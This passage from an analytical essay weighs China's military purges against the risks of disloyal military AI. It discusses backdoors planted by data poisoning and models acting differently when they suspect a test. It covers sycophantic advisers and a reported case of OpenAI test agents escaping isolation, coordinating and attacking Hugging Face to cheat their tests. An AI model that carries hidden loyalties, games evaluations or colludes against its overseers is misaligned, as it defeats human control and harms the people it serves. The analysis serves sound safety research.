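But corruption does not explain why Xi chose these men. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, the political scientist Thomas Christensen calls the charge a "red herring", because anyone near the top of the army has paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. He thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a political threat or took his slow progress towards Xi's military goals as a sign of disloyalty. In the same collection, John Culver stresses Xi's wish to break up officers' patronage networks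 and to have an army that would obey in another crisis like that of 1989. Taylor Fravel argues that a purge this deep suggests Xi was also dissatisfied with the commanders' performance.

The pattern of Xi's purge suggests a campaign for control of the whole army, of which preventing a coup is probably only one part. The purge hit the Rocket Force hardest among the services and the Southern Theater Command, which is responsible for the South China Sea, hardest among the regional commands. Missile crews and southern admirals are badly placed to seize Beijing, and if Xi mainly feared a coup, we might expect him to start with the forces best placed to do so. However, he may have worried more about networks of officers than about particular units, and the purge did reach the Joint Staff Department and the People's Armed Police.

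By Lin and colleagues' count, 29 of the 35 officers Xi promoted to full general or admiral from 2020 onwards were later purged or possibly purged. Political officers share command in every Chinese unit and are supposed to guarantee loyalty, but Miao Hua, who ran the department in charge of them, was also expelled. A ruler with this experience has good reason to find an obedient machine attractive.

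### What the purges have done to readiness

The Chinese military has continued its routine work, and its activity increased in 2025 around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and near Japan. Suyash Desai, another contributor to the CSIS collection, found that the number of exercises near the Indian border had stayed about the same for three or four years, although six senior officials there had been purged. He could not tell whether the quality of the exercises had changed. Frightened officers might prefer safe, scripted exercises, or might train harder to prove their loyalty.

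Larger operations show signs of damage. In 2024 China began two big exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that provoked them. In 2025 the delays were 19 days in April and 12 in December. The April exercise was only a drill, which is smaller and simpler than a full exercise, and the command responsible did not announce the drill's name until the second day. That command had just lost its leader. It got a new one on 22 December and held a larger, better-planned exercise a week later. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and none of the six involved more than one service.

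This fits Talmadge's ranking of military tasks, in which complex operations are the hardest and so the first to deteriorate. But the Taiwan comparison rests on two exercises a year, and Bonny Lin, who led the CSIS count, accepts that China may have delayed the exercises for political reasons.

Analysts disagree more about the long run. Fravel notes that officers usually serve three to five years in each grade before promotion, so experienced replacements will be scarce for some time. Joel Wuthnow expects a temporary disruption, after which younger and better-educated officers could make the army stronger. He worries that they would also be less able to resist Xi if Xi became too optimistic about a war. In The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), the analyst Ruby Osman says that Xi thinks short-term disruption is worth accepting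 for the sake of discipline and readiness later.

By August, new full generals had taken over some key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

### Is China using AI to make up for its officers?

According to a short summary published by the Royal Australian Air Force, China increasingly relies on AI to compensate for command structures that the purges have weakened, while political pressure distorts the data its AI needs. The summary contains no evidence of its own and appears to condense an article by Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo (not the Singaporean major named Lim who wrote about commissars), so it should not count as independent support.

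*China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) bases part of its argument on a study by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, published in Foreign Affairs in March 2026. They examined thousands of Chinese military purchase requests and found prototypes for targeting, hacking, tracking submarines and advising commanders. They concluded that China's leaders do not fully trust the army's chain of command and may look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

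Purchase requests are good evidence of what an army wants but seldom show why. An army that trusted its officers completely would still want to find submarines faster. China's interest in military AI also began before the current purges, so the purges may have added a reason for buying AI but cannot have started the programme. The army's official newspaper, PLA Daily, published 967 articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems in 2018, five years before the defence minister was removed.

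Using AI to make up for inexperience is different from using it to make up for disloyalty. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* argues that China uses AI simulations to replace the combat practice its army has lacked since 1979. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, addresses loyalty more directly, writing that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders could seek AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. She also says that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the army has adopted AI, and that Chinese researchers regard AI command of battles as a distant prospect.

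Xi's visible response to doubts about loyalty has been much more traditional. In November 2026 the army sent a team of lecturers to teach the October meeting's resolution on Party discipline. They gave 37 lectures and held 41 discussion sessions, reaching more than 101,000 people directly.

### What PLA Daily tells its readers

Official Chinese writing rejects the idea that AI should replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The usual reason given is that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

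Most of this increase comes from the newspaper publishing more about AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share insisting on human authority went from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, nearly as fast as those insisting on human authority, so an article about AI and command is only slightly more likely to make this point than in 2018. Lim also counted phrases instead of reading every article closely, so the figures measure how often a phrase appears and are weak evidence of how seriously anyone means it.

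Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read fewer articles more closely and found more varied views. The study covered all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI. Many warned about biased data, loss of control and unintended escalation, and some argued that people would always decide wars. Others expected AI to advise commanders at first, then write whole operational plans, and eventually dominate battlefield decisions. One argument was that AI already outscored most people in difficult examinations and might come to surpass most commanders.

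Lim thinks that if AI is taking over from weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing this on an army that has publicly rejected it. A weakness of this reading is that PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, and Xi is one of the commission's two remaining members, so he at least tolerates the newspaper's position. He also has reason to like it, because he can promote or threaten a human commander who has final responsibility, and dismiss him if a battle goes badly.

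### False reports

The second half of the claim is that purges spoil the data AI depends on. An officer who has seen his superiors purged may report that his unit is ready when it isn't. An AI system that learns from such reports, or uses them to plan, will repeat the error and make it look precise.

Suppose ten brigades have 100 vehicles each. Each reports that 90 are working, but only 60 are. A general asks a planning system whether he has enough for an operation that needs 750 vehicles. The system adds up the reports, gets 900 and approves the operation, although only 600 vehicles work. An experienced chief of staff might have known which commanders exaggerate.

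Lim limits this argument to systems that depend on human reports, such as readiness assessments, supply records and personnel files. False reports have much less effect on a system that tracks submarines from sonar recordings. The systems that would help a ruler do without a trusted staff are therefore the most vulnerable to false reports.

There is good evidence that China's leaders worry about false reporting. Lim notes that new disciplinary regulations in late 2025 warned units not to fake their readiness for war or invent training results. The phrase "data fabrication" appeared in PLA Daily six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, although the new regulations may have prompted some of that attention. The newspaper also discusses the technical quality of AI training data at length, but Lim found no article suggesting that fear of a purge might corrupt the data for military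 AI. He leaves open whether Chinese officers have missed this possibility or cannot write about it in print.

Nobody has shown that false reports have caused a Chinese military AI system to give bad advice, though this is plausible given how such systems work. A planning system that also had data on fuel use, orders for spare parts and satellite images might detect that a brigade's claims were impossible, which could expose dishonest officers. But the army would have to collect data that its officers cannot easily falsify, and let someone report the discrepancies to Xi.

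### Machines that flatter

Even when all its data are accurate, an AI model can mislead a commander through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy can arise because developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with.

In June 2026, PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to military operations. It argued that a flattering system would distort assessments, ignore alternatives and support choices the commander had already made, according to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The newspaper expected more miscalculations and heavier losses as armies used generative AI in command, intelligence and war games. Its warning was general, with no example of an operation that had gone wrong.

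A ruler who turns to AI because he distrusts his officers could still hear only what he wants to hear. Christensen fears that newly promoted Chinese generals will pass only good news to Xi because they have seen what may have happened to those who doubted his timetable. A sycophantic AI system would give him the same good news, though not out of fear. If the system also drew on the generals' reports, Xi might mistake its repetition of their errors for independent confirmation.

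A loyal adviser would warn the ruler about a bad plan rather than flatter him, but training that rewards an AI system for pleasing the ruler does not distinguish loyalty from flattery. A ruler who judges the system's loyalty by how readily it agrees with him will therefore tend to get a worse adviser, much as he would if he chose generals that way.

Sycophancy should be easier to detect in a machine than in a general. Testers can give a system the same facts twice, telling it once that the commander favours an attack and once that he opposes it. If its assessment changes, they know his preference influenced it. They can repeat the test thousands of times and retrain the system, whereas a general would soon realise what they were doing. But the testers need to feel safe reporting that the ruler's favourite system is sycophantic.

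### Who controls the machines?

AI could remove part of the loyalty problem. Machines that replaced soldiers and junior officers would not desert, sell promotions or follow a popular colonel into a coup out of admiration. The ruler would have fewer people to watch, but he would still have to trust those who choose the training data, write the software, install the updates and hold the access codes. Outsiders might also seize control by hacking, which Forethought lists as a separate route to a coup.

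In China many of these people work outside the army. Nouwens notes that China's AI programme benefits from a strong civilian industry, so the ruler would have to watch companies as well as the army. The army officials who buy from those companies may be hard to trust too. Li Shangfu, the defence minister who was removed in 2023, had earlier been in charge of buying weapons, and corrupt purchasing contributed to the removal of the Rocket Force's leaders. Officials who take bribes to accept faulty missiles might also take them to accept AI models that nobody has properly checked.

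A ruler who needs to trust fewer people is not necessarily safer. Suppose an army has 1,000 units, each commander has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, and a coup needs 50 disloyal units. On average ten commanders will be disloyal, and if their loyalties are independent, the chance that at least 50 are disloyal is practically zero. Now suppose all 1,000 units run on copies of one AI model, which has a 1 percent chance of having a secret loyalty. The average number of disloyal units is still ten, but the chance of there being enough for a coup is now 1 percent, because all the copies would share the secret loyalty. Real officers influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller. But plotting officers must risk discovery to recruit one another, as Quinlivan pointed out, while copies of a model with a secret loyalty would not need to recruit.

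A ruler who replaces officers with AI may also have to choose between loyalty and competence when he hires engineers. He could give the work to relatives or reliable Party members, but few of them will know how to build a good military AI system or inspect one for hidden behaviour. Engineers who can do this are likely to have plenty of other employers to choose from, which is one reason able subordinates are less loyal in Zakharov's model. An engineer skilled enough to find a secret loyalty in a system may also be skilled enough to plant one, and the ruler will probably need another engineer to check the first one's work.

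For now, AI seems more likely to add to China's loyalty problem than to solve it. As long as human commanders make the final decisions, Xi still has to worry about their loyalty, and also about whoever supplies the AI advice they receive. Biddle and Zirkle's study of air defences suggests that officers who cannot train freely or speak honestly will also get less out of AI. An army that handed command to machines would depend much less on its officers, but no country has tried this, so the belief that it would make a ruler safer is untested.

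## Which of these mechanisms apply to military AI that may be disloyal?

A state that doubts the loyalty of its military AI is in much the same position as a ruler who fears his officers if it cannot observe loyalty directly, its most capable systems could do it the most harm, and its safeguards restrict what makes those systems useful. Nobody has measured how an army fights after its government restricts AI that it distrusts, so any claim that the damage seen in human armies would recur is an inference. Studies of AI models, mostly in civilian tasks, support some of the steps in that inference.

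### Can a state see whether its AI is loyal?

No government can observe an officer's loyalty directly, and AI has not solved the problem. Critics cited in Sternstein's *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?* (2026) argue that software for reading people's minds from their speech, voices or faces has no scientific backing.

An AI model is easier to examine than an officer because its makers can look at every number inside it, including the parameters that training sets. But they cannot simply read its intentions from those numbers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that a backdoor planted through poisoned training text leaves no obvious trace for a security tool to flag. In an experiment the paper cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, though both sizes are small by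 current standards.

A state can also test a model far more often than any officer would tolerate, and a fresh copy remembers nothing of earlier tests. However, the model may recognise that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, warns that this can skew the results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

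It is unclear how much this matters. *SayDo* (2026) gave AI models hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a robot step by step. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they seemed to suspect a test in 6 percent of the step-by-step runs. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. If a model with those rates suspected a test in 6 percent of runs, testers would measure an unsafe rate of about 38 percent instead of 39, a trivial error. If it suspected a test in every run, they would measure 24 percent and badly underestimate the danger.

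Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task could both look like a test and make a model more careful. In one run, a model recognised that it was in a simulation, considered that it might be right to refuse, and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other evidence that models behave much the same when they say they are in a test as when they don't. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

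These findings mostly concern ordinary models. A model with a secret loyalty would have a stronger reason to behave well when a situation looked like a test, so its test results might be much more misleading. A state can learn more about a model than about an officer, but it still cannot be sure the model is loyal.

### Are the most capable models the most dangerous?

The essay *Secretly loyal AIs* argues that an attacker gains nothing by planting a secret loyalty in a model too weak to act on it, and would do better to wait until models are capable of something such as a successful coup. On this view, a weaker model is safer, much as a less able officer is less likely to succeed in a plot.

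A backdoor requires much less ability. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous weapon that an attacker has altered to spare any target that displays a certain visual marker. A fairly simple image-recognition system could do that, so choosing a weak model would offer little protection.

A model that can do more harm is also not necessarily more likely to do it. The ruler in the earlier example had reason to choose the weaker general only because the able one was more likely to rebel, and a model need not share an able officer's hopes of a job under the next ruler. The closest evidence of a similar link between ability and disloyalty in AI is a study of 24 models, cited by Banerjee and Aarne, in which larger models learned malicious behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. This suggests that capable models may be easier to corrupt, but it does not show that anyone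 is more likely to try to corrupt them or that their makers protect them less well.

A state may also find it easier to separate ability from power in an AI system than in a general. McMahon and Slantchev advised rulers to appoint the best general available and limit his resources, but a general with few troops can still talk other officers into joining him. A brilliant model that only forecasts demand for spare parts can do less harm than a mediocre one that controls missiles, provided that the forecasting model really has no access to anything else.

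### Do precautions make AI less useful?

Some precautions do not restrict the finished system. Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting the computers on which companies build models and checking the training data. Both measures cost money, but neither has to make a model slower or less capable in battle.

A bill that two American senators proposed in October 2026 would also put the burden on the makers, and commanders in the field would notice little difference. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report who has access to their models, any sabotage, and any "concerning" model behaviour, such as unprompted autonomous actions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident.

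Other precautions restrict what the AI may do or learn, and resemble the coup-proofing measures that damaged human armies. The judgements in the table's last column are inferences, not measurements.

| Measure for officers | Counterpart for AI | What happens to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting the loyal | Choosing a weaker but trusted model | Recurs, but is easier to reverse |
| Restricting exercises | Limiting what a model learns | Shrinks for simulated exercises, may grow for field training |
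| Countersigned orders | Human approval | Grows where speed matters |
| Restricted communication | Isolated systems | Recurs |
| Rival forces | Several independently built models | Shrinks, but the protection may be weak |

### Weaker models and narrower training

The closest real case is the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. In a court filing quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026), the government said that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war if it thought the military had crossed its "red lines". The case shows how a state treats a supplier it distrusts, but it shows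 little about hidden disloyalty, because Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May officials were defending Anthropic's exclusion in court while also looking for a way to use its most powerful model, Mythos, against cyber threats. Rulers who dismiss an able general may be similarly tempted to call him back.

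The Pentagon seems to have replaced the models fairly quickly. In September, about six months after the designation, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He also said that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending his own department's decision, so this is weak evidence that the change had no drawbacks. But six months is much less time than an army needs to replace a generation of generals, and a state with several strong suppliers may lose little by dropping one.

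States with fewer models to choose from would probably lose more capability by using only those they trust. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that many smaller states cannot afford to build advanced models but can license them from private companies. If such a state trusts only what its own engineers build, it may have to accept a much weaker model. Saddam Hussein faced a similar limit, since he could not have staffed an army from his own tribe alone.

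Rulers restricted military exercises partly because these gave officers an excuse to move armed units. An AI model can practise on a computer with no weapons attached, so a suspicious state has less reason to limit this kind of practice.

Simulations are not enough, though. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that AI often fails in conditions that differ from its training, sometimes when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. Varied training may not prevent this. A weapon trained on many landscapes may still do badly in the tropics if developers test and adjust it only in temperate Europe.

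A state that kept a suspect model out of field exercises, or hid data about its own forces from the model in case it betrayed them, would risk the model failing in situations its training did not cover. The loss of effectiveness could be greater than with soldiers. Soldiers who have trained only in forests can still recognise a truck in a desert, but a targeting model may not.

### Approval and isolation

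Human approval resembles the commissar's signature, but it causes a much larger proportional delay because AI works so quickly. In a hypothetical case, if a human staff takes three hours to prepare an order and a commissar takes 15 minutes to sign it, the signature makes the process about 8 percent longer. If an AI system prepares the order in ten seconds and a person takes two minutes to approve it, the process takes 13 times as long as it would without approval.

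The army with AI is still far faster than the army with the commissar. A two-minute wait for approval matters only if the enemy can exploit it, as it might in air defence or a fight between drones, particularly if the enemy's own machines do not wait for approval. It hardly matters in planning next week's attack. The Belfer Center study group observes that faster information processing is making armies reconsider whether people should approve each decision, supervise with the power to intervene, or stay out of it. Supervision may not be enough in a fast fight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a scenario in which a system relies on faulty sensors to choose a lethal target and the operator cannot override it in time.

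Isolation is also meant to prevent betrayal by the model's maker. In Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company says it has no "kill switch" for its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and cannot see what they are doing. If so, a maker that turned against the state could not easily sabotage a model already in use, although it could have planted something in the model before deployment.

Isolation can also make AI less useful. An official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's impression. The restrictions probably also protect secrets from ordinary leaks, so suspicion of AI is not the only reason for them.

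A state may also want to keep its AI systems from communicating with one another, much as rulers discouraged officers from meeting. An incident in July 2026 suggests that communication can help AI systems misbehave together. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to cheat on their tests. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and together did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

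Communication made the agents both more capable and more dangerous, the same trade-off Talmadge described for officers who share information. These agents were cheating on a test, which differs from serving an enemy or fighting a war. Still, a restriction that kept disloyal drones from plotting would also keep loyal ones from warning each other of an ambush, so restricting communication would probably make military AI less effective, as it does human armies.

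### Initiative without fear

An officer who shows initiative risks his career and sometimes his life, and Soviet soldiers seem to have fought more cautiously when the secret police watched them closely. An AI system has no career or family to protect, so it need not become timid when monitored or hide bad news to avoid a purge. This is probably the clearest way AI could reduce the harm that loyalty measures do to military effectiveness.

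Training could still make a model behave much like a cautious officer, though not out of fear. If developers penalise a model whenever a supervisor objects to its plans, it may learn to suggest only plans that nobody will question. Developers could try to avoid this by rewarding good but unusual plans, and they can retrain a model more easily than an army can change its officers' habits.

The state also loses a means of control when it replaces officers with AI. Trotsky could threaten the families of officers who might defect, but an AI has no family to threaten. The state can delete or retrain a model, though we do not know whether the prospect of this would deter one with a secret loyalty. A state that cannot rely on threats may depend more on approval and isolation, which do slow its forces down.

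### One flaw in a hundred copies

Copies of one model share any hidden disloyalty. If 100 officers each have an independent 2 percent chance of being disloyal, two will be disloyal on average, and the chance that ten or more are is about 1 in 29,000, so a mass defection is practically impossible. If 100 copies run a model that has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal, the average is still two, but there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 are disloyal and a 98 percent chance that none are.

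An advantage of using the same model in every system is that a flaw found in one copy reveals the flaw in all of them. But a state that finds two disloyal officers among 100 can dismiss them and keep the rest, while a backdoor in its only model may force it to withdraw every system that uses the model, perhaps in the middle of a war.

In practice, copies may behave differently because they meet different circumstances. A backdoor affects only the copies that encounter its trigger. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues counted 533 active agents on the message board, and over 90 percent quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never took part in the board. Some of those that did knowingly risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Human plotters find such sacrifices hard to arrange because each would prefer someone else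 to take the risk.

To avoid depending on one model, the army could give five independently built models 20 units each. If each model has a separate 2 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 10 percent, but the chance that compromised models control most of the army, which would take at least three, falls to about 1 in 13,000. The army accepts more frequent small betrayals in return for protection against a large one, as a ruler does when he divides his forces.

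This protection depends on the models being independent. Suppose half of each model's 2 percent risk comes from a common source, such as poisoned text on the public internet that all five companies use for training. The chance that all five are compromised is then at least 1 percent, which is half the risk of using a single model and about 130 times the risk that a majority of five independent models are compromised.

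### How independent are different models?

Studies of ordinary mistakes suggest that AI models are less independent than they look. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters a group is worth is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the size of the group and r is the correlation between its members' errors. With r at about 0.68, ten copies are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, and a hundred would be worth only about 1.5.

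Using different companies' models helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If the same holds for military tasks, a state that buys the most accurate models may also be buying the ones most likely to fail together.

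Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for the same 224 problems, then combined the programs by majority vote. Using five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30 percent. They also cite a well-known experiment in which separate teams of human programmers wrote programs that often failed on the same inputs.

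Choosing models that work differently may help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produced their answers. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that using several versions can still be useful when failures coincide, although the ideal case is then ruled out.

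All these studies concern unintentional errors. An enemy agent who works at one company could corrupt its model without affecting anyone else's, so models might share secret loyalties less often than they share errors. But poisoned text on the internet could reach several companies at once. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher affected DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by planting text in public code repositories. Nobody has measured how often such attacks would compromise several models together.

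Using several AI models should have fewer drawbacks than maintaining a rival army, however much protection it provides. A regular army may resent a new guard force and attempt a coup, but AI models have no status or budget to defend against each other. Michael also gave a reason for using several models that is unrelated to loyalty. He said relying on one was a mistake because another company's model might overtake it. Where several good models are available, using them may even improve an army's performance. The main expense is likely to be checking each model, because an attacker has five chances to get in if the army uses five models.

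### Who is the suspected traitor?

A ruler who fears a coup may accept a greater risk of losing a war in return for a smaller risk of losing power. That choice makes less sense if he suspects a foreign enemy of corrupting his AI, because the betrayal would probably come during a war and harm both him and the state.

The earlier numbers for the two generals illustrate this. Suppose an able AI model has a 15 percent chance of being compromised and otherwise wins 80 percent of wars. A weaker but trusted model has a 3 percent chance of being compromised and otherwise wins 50 percent. A compromised model always loses a war but does no harm in peacetime. The chance of winning is 68 percent with the able model (0.85 × 0.8) and about 49 percent with the trusted one (0.97 × 0.5). The ruler and the state should both prefer the able model, however likely war is. The trusted model is better only if the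 able one has more than about a 39 percent chance of being compromised.

With the same numbers that made the loyal general the better choice when war was unlikely, the abler general is now the better choice, because disloyalty and weakness both lead to defeat in war. This suggests that a state worried about foreign sabotage should restrict its AI only where the restrictions improve its chances in war. It could still restrict its AI too much or too little, but its ruler would have less reason to do so deliberately.

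Besides foreign enemies, Banerjee and Aarne list insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as suspects. A terrorist or an AI with unintended goals would probably threaten both the ruler and the state, but an insider might be working for a domestic rival. The ruler would then have the same reason as in traditional coup-proofing to protect himself, even if doing so weakened the army.

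A government may also disagree with others about what counts as disloyalty. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Such a shutdown resembles the failing Paine identified in armies that neither seize power nor fight for the ruler. Two of the three judges upheld the exclusion in September. A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety.

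The appeals court did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade association, explains that the majority looked at what the company does, "not *why*" it does it. The dissenting judge thought Congress meant the law for hostile actors who use deception. Judging a supplier only by its actions spares a state from having to prove a motive, which is difficult, and an army that needs a system to work may not care why it stops. But it would also let a ruler treat refusing an illegal order as disloyalty. His interests would then conflict with the state's again, because a model that refused to help him seize power would protect the state from him.

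## What does guarding against disloyal AI cost in performance?

An army could directly measure how much safeguards against disloyal AI reduce performance by running the same system with and without them in the same exercises. It would have good reason to keep the results secret, because an enemy could use them to learn how much the safeguards slow or weaken the army. The nearest public evidence comes from civilian AI models and from the Pentagon's dispute with one supplier. This evidence consists of test scores, waiting times and contract terms, so it is only a rough indication of how well a force would fight.

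### Training a model to protect its principal

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to look after the person they worked for, then tested whether this made them worse at anything else. The agents handled civilian tasks such as negotiating rent or recommending investments. Agents without this training often gave too much away. In one rental negotiation, OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.5 told the other side its user's budget.

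The training had two aims, to keep private facts from the other party and to stop false information from swaying the agent's decisions. Secrecy training worked like this:

1. The agent writes several replies to the same message.
2. A second AI model plays the other party. It reads each reply and tries to work out the principal's private facts, without seeing the principal's file.
3. A third model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for progress on the task (U) and from 0 to 1 for how much the opponent learned (L).
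4. The reply earns a reward of U − 0.5L, and training makes the agent more likely to write replies that beat the group's average.

An agent that says nothing useful scores 0, so it cannot succeed just by keeping quiet. An agent that completes the task but reveals everything scores 0.5, while one that makes two-thirds of the possible progress and reveals nothing scores 0.67.

The researchers trained the agents to resist manipulation by giving them files that mixed genuine evidence with misleading claims. The agents earned most of their reward for choosing the option the genuine evidence supported.

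The three trained models were small, with four to eight billion parameters. After training, all three revealed much less and performed better on their tasks.

| Model | Private information revealed | Progress on the task | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 19.0% | 52.5% → 59.5% | 53.7% → 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.1% → 62.8% | 58.6% → 71.3% |
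| Marin-8B | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.5% → 62.5% | 51.6% → 80.5% |

Huang and colleagues then gave the smallest model four tests unrelated to loyalty. Its scores rose by 3.7 and 2.6 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems and by about 2.4 points on a story comprehension test. It also solved roughly one more of 30 competition problems. These gains come from a single training run and could be due to chance, but they make a large loss of ability unlikely for this model.

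Loyalty training did involve a trade-off between two kinds of loyalty, keeping secrets and resisting manipulation. A model trained only on secrecy earned a secrecy reward of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for one also trained to resist manipulation, but the secrecy-only model was poor at resisting manipulation. Skill training could also reduce loyalty. When the researchers trained the original Qwen model only on school mathematics, its mathematics improved but its scores for both kinds of loyalty fell. An army that retrains a model for a new job may therefore need to check the model's loyalty again.

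The study assumes that the threat comes from outsiders who question or mislead the agent, so none of its tests involve a secretly disloyal model. Such a model could pass every test by guarding its principal's secrets from strangers, yet still give them to anyone who knew the trigger. The training opponent also stayed the same, whereas a real enemy would learn from its failures. The protection largely carried over to a different opponent, against which Qwen kept 86.5 percent of its improvement in secrecy. But that opponent could also only talk to the agent, not tamper with its training.

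This kind of training could help a military planning system resist enemy deception, apparently with little loss of performance. It would do much less against a traitor who helped build the system.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A state could also make a disloyal model less dangerous by keeping certain knowledge out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company reduced the model's ability to attack computers as fears grew that increasingly autonomous AI would make hacking much worse.

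Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

A fall of 9.5 percentage points means that the model failed twice as often. How much this would matter to a military hacking unit depends on whether it can retry. If the test score were the chance of completing each step of an attack, and an attack needed five steps in a row with no retries, the chance of success would fall from about 61 percent to 35 percent. If the attack needed only one step and the unit could try it twice, the chance would fall only from about 99 percent to 96 percent. The loss therefore matters most when a failed attempt would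 alert the enemy, since the unit might not get another try.

Hacking skill also helps an army find weaknesses in its own networks before an enemy does, so removing it from a model could weaken defence as well as attack. But a supply unit doesn't need a model that can hack, so an army could give the restricted model to most of its units and keep the full one for its hackers. It would then have to trust the hackers' model more than the others.

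Moonshot's model did not become weak in general. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes most of the launch announcement as a list of benchmark gains. But the model also had much more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) than its predecessor, and it might have gained still more if Moonshot had left the hacking material in.

The performance loss was modest partly because the restriction left most of the model's hacking ability intact. A disloyal model that could pass 81 percent of a hacking test might still do great damage to its own side. An army would have to remove far more of that ability to make the model harmless, and the performance loss would probably rise steeply because hacking and ordinary programming rely on much of the same knowledge.

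### Testing and approval

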